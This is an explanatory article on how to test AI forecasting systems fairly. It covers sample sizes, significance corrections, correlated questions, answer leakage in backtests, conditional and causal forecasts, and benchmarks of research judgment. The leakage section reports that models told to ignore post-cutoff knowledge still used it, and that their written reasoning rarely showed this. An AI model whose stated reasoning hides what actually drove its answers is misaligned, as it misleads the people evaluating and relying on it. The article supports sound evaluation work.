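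Mantic tested its system on 200 other numerical questions, all asked after 15 September 2026. The system was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, run at a medium setting, and cost one-fifteenth as much per forecast. This is good evidence that Mantic made forecasting cheaper, but much weaker evidence about how well the system forecasts company results more than a year ahead, or whether it can beat the professional analysts who follow those companies.

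Generating many questions is still useful for training. Mantic's system wrote 45,000 questions from news articles, such as how many ships Japan's foreign ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf. Thinking Machines reports that a model trained on these questions also improved on public questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi. Machine-written questions therefore seem to exercise some of the same skills as human-written ones.

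### Political scientists and AI systems

Bright Line Watch, a group of academics that monitors US democracy, surveyed 568 political scientists in July 2026 about possible threats to democracy, such as officials refusing to certify an election. It published their forecasts next to those of Metaculus users and AI systems from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

The forecasts are too recent to rank the forecasters. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 events it tracks for 2025 and 2026 had occurred, but an event that happened before a forecast can't be used to score that forecast. The other 26 could still happen before the end of the year, and some of the new questions cover 2027 and 2028.

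The questions on which the groups disagreed will be the most useful for comparing their accuracy. Metaculus users and the political scientists, after a correction for past pessimism, saw little chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the November 2026 election, while the AI systems gave it a higher probability. All the groups considered it extremely unlikely that officials would block the certification of an election over fraud or foreign interference, so the result of that question will reveal little about which group is more accurate.

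Even where the groups disagree, one election can't show which has better judgment. If the true chance of such refusals were 15%, an AI forecast of 20% would be closer than an expert forecast of 5%, but it would score worse 85% of the time.

The groups also disagreed about how the political scientists would rate US democracy at the end of 2026, on a scale from 0 to 100. Metaculus users expected 51, which would be a new low. Mantic and FutureSearch expected 56. The rating in the July survey was 60, but Mantic made its forecasts in June, when the latest rating was 57. If the final rating is near 56, Mantic's forecast will have been accurate, but repeating the latest rating would have been about as accurate.

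The comparison is also uneven because the forecasts were made at different times. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's forecasts to 16 June and gives 27 July as the cutoff for the political scientists. The Metaculus forecasts come from 11 August, so Metaculus users could use eight more weeks of news than Mantic's system. The political scientists also answered questions on only six of the main events, too few for a reliable score even after all six resolve.

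Political scientists may also be easier to beat than their credentials suggest. Bright Line Watch had already checked their earlier forecasts of 69 negative events whose outcomes were clear, with an average of 254 expert forecasts per event (*Our Work*). The experts tended to be too pessimistic. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* found that experts who had answered only one or two of Bright Line Watch's surveys were the most pessimistic and the least accurate, while those who had answered ten or more were less pessimistic and more accurate.

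This is why Bright Line Watch now publishes both raw and corrected expert forecasts. As with biased market prices, an AI would have to beat the corrected version to show that its forecasts contain more information than the political scientists' do.

### Predicting research results

Research results are good for testing AI forecasts on niche questions because specialists are available, outcomes are plentiful, and there is usually no crowd forecast. In 2024, researchers found that language models could tell real neuroscience results from altered ones more often than neuroscientists could, and that a model could predict the effects of many social-science experiments fairly well. Those models are several generations old, and later studies have tested other fields, including AI research.

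*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared an AI system with researchers at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. The 45 pairs of ideas, all about language models, covered five topics, with five researchers for each topic. The researchers' majority vote picked the better idea in 22 pairs (48.9%), and the AI system picked it in 29 (64.4%).

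The study describes this as substantially surpassing human experts, but 45 pairs is a very small sample. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, so the result doesn't show how well they could have done with a day to read the literature.

The study also reports that the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, reached a combined 60%. Choosing the winner afterward raises the score, so this isn't good evidence that some of the experts had skill. If five people each guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. So the AI may have beaten people who were essentially guessing. They were experts in the field, but knowing a field well may not help much in predicting which of two new ideas will work.

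Larger samples are possible. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards, which rank methods by measured performance, and used them to train small models. A comparison with human experts on that many outcomes would depend much less on luck, though the experts would still need enough time and information to answer well.

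*SciPredict* (2026) compared models with experts at predicting the results of experiments in 33 narrow fields of natural science, with each expert answering questions in their own field. Some models did marginally better than the experts, even without web search. But unlike the models, the experts could tell which results they were able to predict. They were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered least predictable.

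When a forecast will guide a decision, it matters whether the forecaster is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. A laboratory could trust its experts when they feel sure and run the experiment when they don't. An AI that is right slightly more often, but equally confident in its right and wrong answers, gives the laboratory no way to tell which experiments it can skip.

*TasteVal* (2026) tests a related skill in AI research. Models read descriptions of experiments, some proposed by people and some by AI, and predict each experiment's score. Accurate predictions would let researchers skip experiments with foreseeable results and use their computing budget on uncertain ones. Lucky guesses are also less likely than with the 45 pairs, because models predict a number rather than choose between two ideas.

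## How much evidence shows that an AI forecaster is better?

It may take hundreds or thousands of questions to show that an AI beats a market, even if the AI always gives the true probability. More questions reduce the effect of luck, but they can't correct a biased test, such as one in which the model had access to the answers.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the market price is b, the true probability is q, and the AI always states q exactly. The AI's edge on a question is (1 − b)² − (1 − q)² if the event happens and b² − q² if it doesn't. Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives the average, and the gap between them, 2(b − q), gives the variance:

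average edge = (b − q)²

variance = 4q(1 − q)(b − q)²

Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average edge is the square root of the variance divided by n. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the measured edge must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the AI to have an 80% chance of passing, its true edge must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Squaring 2.80 gives about 7.85, so the number of questions needed is:

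n = 7.85 × 4q(1 − q) ÷ (b − q)²

| | Uncertain events | Rare events |
|---|---|---|
| True probability, which the AI states | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Market price | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Edge if the event happens | −0.09 | −0.0197 |
| Edge if it doesn't | +0.11 | +0.0003 |
| Average edge | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Independent questions needed | about 785 | about 3,100 |

Counting events gives the same numbers. In the first case, the midpoint between the two forecasts is 55%, so the AI wins if fewer than about 432 of the 785 events happen. The expected number is about 392, and chance typically moves the count by 14 in either direction. In the second case, the AI wins if fewer than about 47 of 3,100 events happen, and the expected number is 31, so the result depends on a few dozen events even though the market price is twice the true probability.

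Both cases favor the AI by assuming it knows the true probability, which no real forecaster does. If the AI in the first case forecast 47% instead of 50%, the test would need about 1,600 questions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 350 predictions are enough to detect an edge of 0.02 with a one-sided test, which checks only whether the AI is better. A two-sided test would need about 440. They assume that every event has a true probability of 50% and that the AI and the market differ by 15 percentage points. An edge of 0.02 then requires the market to be wrong by about 14 points and the AI by less than one. A smaller edge is more realistic against a busy market, and by their formula, detecting an edge of 0.005 would take more than 5,500 predictions.

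Many published comparisons are much smaller. In Alur and colleagues' test on 64 live markets, their AI led by 0.011. If forecasts differ by 15 points on uncertain events, a test of that size cannot reliably detect an edge smaller than about 0.05. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), an AI system scored 83.8 on a 100-point accuracy scale and the crowd scored 81.5, but with 200 market questions, chance could explain the difference.

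Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only questions where the AI and the market clearly disagree. They say this would shrink the standard error, but by their formula, larger disagreements increase it. The idea could still work. If the AI is right, its edge grows with the square of the disagreement, while the standard error grows only in proportion to the disagreement.

### Related questions and shared questions

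The formula assumes independent questions, but the outcomes of 50 House races can all depend on one national swing. Suppose a test has groups of m questions, and the AI's edges on any two questions in a group have a correlation of r. Then n questions are worth only about this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.2 within groups, 1,000 questions in groups of 20 provide as much evidence as about 208 independent questions. If all 1,000 belong to one group, they provide as much as about five, and adding another thousand to that group would make almost no difference.

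One solution is to treat each group as a single result. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compares market and forecast errors in several US cities. New York, Philadelphia and Chicago can share a weather system, so the study averages the difference in error across cities to get one number per date. To estimate uncertainty, it resamples blocks of ten consecutive dates, which allows for weather that lasts several days.

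A test is much more precise if both sides answer the same questions. Suppose the true probability is 80%, the AI says 80% and the market says 70%, so the AI's score is better by 0.01 on average. If the event doesn't happen, both get a large penalty, but most of it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The test then needs about 500 questions to detect the AI's advantage. If the AI and the market answered separate sets of equally difficult questions, the penalties would not cancel in this way, and each side would need about 6,500 questions.

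Liptay and colleagues compared AI agents on Bench to the Future 2, a benchmark of 1,417 questions that they report can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score. In their closest comparison, the average of four agents trailed their best system by 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.011. The margin of error was about 0.0045, so a measured difference slightly larger than 0.004 would have been significant. But the test would often miss a true difference of 0.004. The true difference would have to be about 0.006 to have an 80% chance of being detected.

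The margin of error was twice as large, about 0.010, for the comparison between the agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a benchmark's precision also depends on which forecasters it compares. The benchmark has no crowd forecast, so it can show which AI is better but not whether any of them beats a crowd.

### When hundreds of forecasters compete

On a leaderboard with hundreds of entrants, some will seem to beat the market by luck. If 400 entrants have no edge and each has a 2.5% chance of a statistically significant win by chance, about ten will appear to have beaten the market.

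Luck will also exaggerate the best score. Among 100 entrants with no edge, the luckiest typically scores about 2.5 standard errors above zero. In a test with 350 questions and 15-point disagreements, that would look like an edge of 0.02, the same edge that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's 350 predictions are supposed to detect.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that entrants can also raise their chance of finishing first by gambling. Suppose 100 questions all resolve yes if one party wins an evenly balanced election and no if it loses. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and scores 0.25. A gambler who answers 100% scores either a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. The gambler does worse on average, but if several entrants gamble on each party, a gambler will always come first. The winner of a human forecasting contest in 2022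 admitted to choosing answers that maximized the chance of winning.

A false-discovery correction makes it harder for lucky entrants to pass. In the most common version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher ranks the entrants' p-values from smallest to largest. With N entrants, the limit for the entrant in place k is 0.05 × k ÷ N. The researcher finds the last place at which the p-value is within its limit, then accepts that entrant and everyone ranked above it. Here is an invented example with ten entrants:

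| Place | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 to 10 | all above 0.10 | 0.030 to 0.050 | No |

Without the correction, the fifth entrant would also have passed. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which sets every entrant's limit at 0.05 ÷ N, would have accepted only the first. The false-discovery method allows a few mistakes to find more real winners. On average, no more than about 5% of the entrants it accepts should be false winners.

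Dominus used this correction when he found that none of the 527 ForecastBench entries demonstrably beat the market price. The three smallest p-values for apparent wins were 0.004, 0.017 and 0.035, while the limits for the first three places were about 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003. A lone winner would have been hard to confirm in any case, because he calculated p-values by redrawing the questions 2,000 times. The smallest possible value was therefore 0.0005, and the correction could have accepted an entry only if at least six had reached that minimum. More redraws would solve this problem but wouldn't help an entry whose p-value really is 0.004.

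### How answers leak into backtests

Developers often run backtests because live questions take weeks or months to resolve. But even a backtest with thousands of questions can give the wrong answer if information from after the forecast date leaks in.

The most direct source of leakage is the model's training data. Developers usually publish a cutoff date, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are unreliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. When the researchers told the model that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November, though it may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the meeting in October. The researchers suggest allowing a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

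Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions, some about events before all of the models' cutoffs and some about events after them. The models did much better on the earlier events. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 shrank the gap by 48%. The later questions may have been harder, which could explain some of the remaining gap. But on the same questions from late 2024, a DeepSeek model whose training data covered most of that period did better than GPT-5.1, which had an earlier cutoff (0.136 against 0.204, where lower is better). On events after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

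The problem didn't show in the models' written reasoning. Models trained to reason at length mentioned forbidden information in only about 1% of their explanations, yet had larger remaining gaps than the other models. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because models can't reliably tell when a piece of their knowledge dates from.

Web search is another source of leakage, even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter by searching for information on 393 resolved Metaculus questions and excluding anything published after each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, a page gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The leaking pages included a missile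 database from 2017 that its owners had kept updating and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues found that a language model's score improved from 0.242 with only clean pages to 0.108 with pages that had major leaks. They used 93 questions for which they had already found a page with the answer, so the result shows how much a leak helps when there is one, but not how much leaks improve the average backtest.

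In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how much search results leak outcomes. They saved search results for 150 Kalshi and Polymarket questions while the questions were still open, then repeated some of the searches for 60 of them after the outcome was known. Even with a date filter, results from the search service Exa practically gave away the outcome for 92% of these 60 questions. A Gemini model scored 0.080 using the filtered Exa results and 0.224 using results that another service, Tavily, had returned before the outcome was known. On the full set of questions, with evidence saved in time, the best of the four models they ranked scored 0.217, worse than the market's 0.176. A leaky backtest could therefore have made a model that clearly lost to the market appear to beat it by a wide margin.

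### Why leakage looks like an edge

Leaked information about an outcome helps a model most when the outcome surprised the crowd, because a nearly correct crowd forecast leaves little room for improvement. A model with partial leaked information can therefore look exactly like one with real forecasting skill, because in both cases the model's forecast differs from the market's and turns out to be right.

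Even a faint memory of an outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that without any memory, a model would give 60% to an event that happens, for a Brier penalty of 0.16. If a vague memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested the effect by training two copies of a model on news-style documents about past questions, with the outcomes included for only one copy. One document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, as much as the edge that takes 785 questions to detect in the earlier example. With 64 documents per question, the improvement was 0.063.

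Researchers often look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie show that this check doesn't work. Four of the five leading models they tested seemed to show leakage even though every question had resolved after their cutoffs. The models did better on the older questions, probably because they knew more about the world as it was near the end of their training.

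Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks. One tests for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually. The other compares the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. They found a clear sign of leakage in GPT-5.5 and no significant leakage in several other models. But the checks could reliably detect only leaks worth about 0.05 or more, which is several times a realistic edge over a market, so passing them doesn't show that a backtested edge of 0.01 is real.

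Saving web pages before the outcome is known prevents most leaks through search. FutureSearch collected about 10,000 pages for each question in Bench to the Future 2 while the question was still open. But saved pages don't help if the model learned the outcome in training. The questions were from late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had a training cutoff in January 2026, seemed to have information about them that it shouldn't have had.

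The order of search results can also leak information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, results about the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although the institute became world-famous only during the pandemic. The search tool in Bench to the Future 2 has this weakness because it ranks its saved pages with a current Google search.

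In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), the leading agents roughly matched Polymarket prices, but on only 54 questions, which is too few to tell whether the two were equally accurate or one was considerably better. To keep out later information, the benchmark ranks saved pages using only information from before the forecast date. It also allows live web pages, but only after a language model that sees neither the question nor its answer has checked them for later information.

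### Which questions count, and when

A test can be biased even if nothing leaks, because the choice of questions can give away the answers. In 2021, one could reasonably ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. But a forecaster who knows the question is in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because the testers must already know the outcome and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the testers could already have confirmed any possible answer.

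People who write questions from later news reports have a similar problem, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. One data set that Paleka and colleagues examined includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could also see the outcomes when they wrote some of their questions.

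The mix of subjects can determine the result. More than half of Tao and colleagues' data came from standard sports questions, such as who would win a match, and on these the models came within 0.004 of the market. Almost all of the market's lead came from other subjects, including album sales, review scores and awards. A different choice of questions could have produced near-parity or a much larger lead for the market.

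Wrongly recorded outcomes distort the comparison most when events are rare. In the earlier example, the events had a true probability of 1% and a market price of 2%. If the testers record the wrong outcome on 1% of those questions, the events will appear to happen 1.98% of the time. The market's 2% will look almost exactly right, and an AI that correctly forecast 1% will score worse than the market. Paleka and colleagues cite earlier work that found error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool looked up the outcomes.

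Forecasters can also lose points by misreading a question's rules. One question in Bench to the Future 2 was whether Nigerian university lecturers would declare a strike of at least a week between 15 October and the end of 2025. A two-week strike was already under way, and an AI agent at first concluded that the answer was yes, but then noticed that strikes begun before 15 October didn't count. If the rules are ambiguous, the best score may go to whoever best guessed the organizers' interpretation, even if someone else predicted events better.

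Early results can also mislead. If a question is whether something will happen by December, a yes can arrive at any time, but a no usually has to wait until December. Suppose there are 100 such questions with a deadline a year away, each with a 20% chance of a yes, and the yes answers arrive evenly over the year. After three months, about five questions will have resolved, all of them yes. A forecaster who said 90% every time will have a Brier score of 0.01 on those questions, far better than the 0.64 of a forecaster who correctly said 20%. Scoring each question only after its deadline, even if the answer is known earlier, avoids this problem.

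### A convincing test

The organizers first have to decide how large an edge would matter. To detect an edge of 0.01 when the AI and the market typically differ by 15 percentage points on uncertain events, they need about 1,800 independent questions. If the questions come in related groups of three, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they need about 2,500.

The organizers should then select questions by a published rule, so that neither they nor the AI's developer can favor easy ones. Tao and colleagues used contracts that closed within 14 days and had prices between 10% and 90%, with quotas for each subject and only one question per event. To find out whether AI does better in thin markets, the organizers would also need quotas for trading volume. The rule should also cover missing forecasts. If a missing forecast is scored as the market price, the AI can skip a question to avoid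 disagreeing with the market, but the question still counts toward its average.

The AI's developer must register every forecast before the outcome is known. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a forecasting project that publicly claimed its system beat the market on 70% of about 2,000 predictions. Nobody can check the claim, because the individual predictions no longer exist. In the two small tests for which results survive, the system beat the market on 1 of 15 events in one and 11 of 29 in the other.

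Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a way to register forecasts without showing them to competitors. The developer combines the forecasts with a secret random string, runs them through a function that produces a short code, and publishes the code. After the deadline, the developer reveals the forecasts and the string, and anyone can check that they produce the same code, which they wouldn't if even one forecast had been changed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have published only simulated results from their system, so it doesn't yet provide evidence about any real model.

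The organizers should record the market price at the same deadline, because comparing an AI's forecasts with ForecastBench's ten-day-old prices could give the AI most of a 0.01 edge without any special skill. In a thin market, they should record the best offers to buy and sell as well as the last trade.

Finally, the organizers should publish one main analysis in advance, including the score, the treatment of related questions and the date of the final count. A researcher who tries ten independent analyses of an AI with no edge has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result at the 5% level. Checking the results repeatedly as they arrive also raises the chance of a false alarm, from 5% with one check to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks. ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models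 predict the future?*, so people could wait for a favorable day to announce that an AI has won. ForecastBench limits this by making new models wait 50 days before they join its main leaderboard.

An AI may still win one test by luck if a single election or recession affected many of the questions. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new questions. An AI that won the first test by guessing an election correctly would then need another lucky guess to win the second.

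## Does a good record on short-term questions carry over to harder kinds?

A forecaster with a good record on questions that resolve within months is probably good at other questions of that kind. The record is weaker evidence of skill at conditional questions, questions about the next few decades, and judgments that no outcome will settle. People often need help with these harder kinds. For example, a finance minister may care less about who will win the next election than about what a tax cut would do to employment.

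### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. As with Mantic's company forecasts, researchers can score it only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, they need five times as many questions to get the same number of scores. Prediction markets rarely offer such contracts, partly because the exchange has to refund everyone when the condition fails, as Alexander notes.

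*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) originally avoided this problem by asking about pairs of events. In its set of 1,000 questions for language models, half combined two ordinary questions. For each pair, the model gave the probability that both events would happen, only the first would, only the second would, and neither would. One of the four always comes true, so every pair can be scored. The answers also imply a conditional forecast. For example, if a model gives a 20% chance of a US recession and a 2% chance of both a recession and a record high in the stock market, its implied chance of a record high if there is a recession is 10%.

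Many pairs test very little because their events are unrelated. For example, the chance that the stock market hits a record and Spain wins the World Cup is the product of the two separate chances. Karger and colleagues also gave none of the pairs to people, because superforecasters' time is expensive. The results therefore can't show whether models were worse than humans at judging how events are connected.

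The Forecasting Research Institute later tested conditional questions, and the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand what conditional questions meant. Alexander reported this in November 2026 after talking to people at the Institute. He dates the test to about a year earlier and gives no figures. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditionals, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than the average smart person. They expect gradual improvement. The Institute is preparing a new test.

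### When "if" doesn't mean "because"

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what causes what. In Alexander's example, a voter who asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad if the opposition wins usually wants to know whether an opposition victory would harm the economy. But a weak economy can also help the opposition win.

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before the election, and the winner has no effect on it at all:

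| | Weak economy before the election | Strong economy before the election |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the opposition wins | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a bad economy a year later, whoever wins | 60% | 20% |

In 100 such elections, the opposition wins 60, and a bad economy follows 28 of those victories, or 47%. The government wins 40, and a bad economy follows 12 of those, or 30%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter would be wrong to attribute any of the 17-point gap to electing the opposition.

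The remedy is to compare elections held when the economy was in the same state. Among elections held in a weak economy, the chance of a bad economy a year later is 60% whoever wins, so the gap disappears. Many other factors can affect both the election and the later economy, including wars, tariffs and the president's popularity. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster, but an AI could make a separate forecast for each at a modest cost. Alexander says at least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the AI leaves out an important shared cause.

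Checking a causal forecast is harder still, because nobody can observe what the economy would have done under the loser.

### Replaying a game

In a computer game, researchers can observe both outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. A program plays the game to turn 60 and saves it. The AI forecaster reads a report on each civilization's cities, money, territory and history, then answers questions about later turns, such as whether the Komi will have more than 25 cities on turn 240. The program plays on, and the answers are available immediately.

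Lee and colleagues tested causal forecasts by loading the saved game, changing one thing and playing it forward again. In one experiment they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 extra gold. They told the AI about the change and asked for a new forecast, then scored both the new and original forecasts against what happened in the changed game to see whether knowing about the change had helped.

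It helped all nine models compared, most of them released in 2025. The average improvement in Brier score was 0.029 to 0.057 for the change of government and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The models could therefore partly predict what the changes would do.

They may not have had a very good idea, however. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the original game and 0.165 with an added "if" that changed nothing, so the wording alone didn't worsen its score. With the real change of government, it scored 0.360, much worse than always answering 50%. A likely explanation is that the new government overturned many outcomes, and the model adjusted its forecasts in the right direction but by too little.

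The method can't yet show how much of a forecasting record carries over. Lee and colleagues call the causal tests demonstrations, and they haven't released the questions that would test ordinary conditional forecasts in the game, so nobody can compare the two kinds of forecast. Each version of a game also ran only once, so if a civilization becomes a republic and then loses a war, bad luck in battle may be the reason. They suggest playing each version many times with different random events to estimate the probability of each outcome. Even then, the game would differ from the real world because Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, whereas real governments and companies adapt to one another.

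### Forecasts over decades

The best evidence on very long-range forecasts comes from human forecasters. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, the Good Judgment Project psychologist, asked experts on world politics what would happen over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

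The questions covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out a test, and which countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, since nobody could be expected to name the US president 25 years ahead. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997, spending only about a minute on each country. The table compares specialists in each subject with the other forecasters and with a constant forecast of the base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

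| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: constant forecast | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: constant forecast | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Scores worsened with time on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Some of that decline is unrelated to skill, because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which makes outcomes more uncertain and worsens the constant forecast's score too. The nuclear specialists still had half the constant forecast's error at 25 years. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third smaller than the constant forecast's at 5 and 10 years, but only about a tenth smaller at 25.

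The subject seems to have mattered more than the time span. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a change that happened than to one that didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. On 25-year nuclear questions, specialists scored 0.97 and other forecasters 0.89. On border questions, the best score was 0.86, even though those forecasts looked only five years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists had an advantage on nuclear weapons because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political scientists have no comparable theory of when borders move.

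These results are encouraging for long-range forecasting, but the nuclear evidence depends on just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The time spans also overlap. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so anyone who thought this likely in 1997 scored well at 5, 10 and 25 years for a single correct judgment. This overlap makes it less impressive that the group with better five-year forecasts also had better 25-year ones.

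A long record may be even weaker evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. The specialists scored better because nobody did. If a nuclear war had broken out, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 to the others' 0.73. We can't tell whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or the world was lucky. Both groups gave about 30% for the next 50 years and about 40% for the next 100, so their records offer no reason to prefer one group's answer.

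AI systems have no comparable record yet. ForecastBench collects forecasts on its dataset questions at eight time spans, from a week to ten years, but the ten-year forecasts from its first round don't come due until 2034. Some may never be scored, because an agency that measures something reliably today may stop before a forecast comes due, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out.

Freeciv provides faster evidence, though only about the game. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead and 0.287 for questions 150 turns ahead. On the more distant questions, they would have done better by answering 50% every time. They made almost no mistakes on questions about the current turn, so they were reading the reports correctly, but they were too confident about later turns. For 180 or more turns ahead, about half of the civilizations' treasuries ended up below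 a level that the model had given them only a 10% chance of falling below.

### Research judgment, with and without an answer

Some important judgments in research, such as which problem to study or which experiment to run next, aren't forecasts. Two 2026 benchmarks with similar names tested AI on such decisions and produced very different results.

In *TasteVal*'s main test, a model works on one of eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data. It designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem became the standard.

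Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, so a result that took an expert 40 hours of computing would take the model about 17. The model was probably ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37). An average of only three experts tried each problem, and a larger group might have produced a more efficient best attempt.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody carries out the proposals, so the correct answer is whichever one an experienced researcher preferred. According to the paper, much safety research concerns the risks of future AI systems, and no quick experiment would show which proposal is more valuable. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other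 researchers. Most models did about as well as a coin toss, including Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Fable 5. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points.

The human figure of 77% came only after considerable filtering. Ten researchers scored proposals written by an AI, and at first they agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models, unlike the researchers, had no chance to talk over their answers. The respondent accepted this but argued that it is fairer to let a model reason for longer. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's score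 from 48% to 60%.

### Why disagreement doesn't prove error

A 60% agreement rate could mean that the researchers' preferences are always right and the AI is right 60% of the time. But it could also mean that the AI is always right and the researchers are right 60% of the time. More generally, if the AI is right with probability a, the researchers are right with probability r, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability:

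ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Swapping a and r gives the same answer, so we can't tell from agreement alone which side has better judgment. Comparing it with how often the researchers agree with one another doesn't tell us either. If they trained in the same programs and read the same papers, they may share the same mistakes, and an AI without those mistakes would agree with them less often than they agree among themselves.

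Some of the disagreement here is clearly error by the AI. Models changed their stated preference by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, which is a mistake whichever proposal is better. (The next section covers other checks that don't need an outcome.) The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points.

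Other disagreements have no clear answer. Baig and colleagues analyzed the researchers' discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work. Experiments could settle many of those. They attributed another 21% to differences in how researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility, and no experiment can show which weighting is correct.

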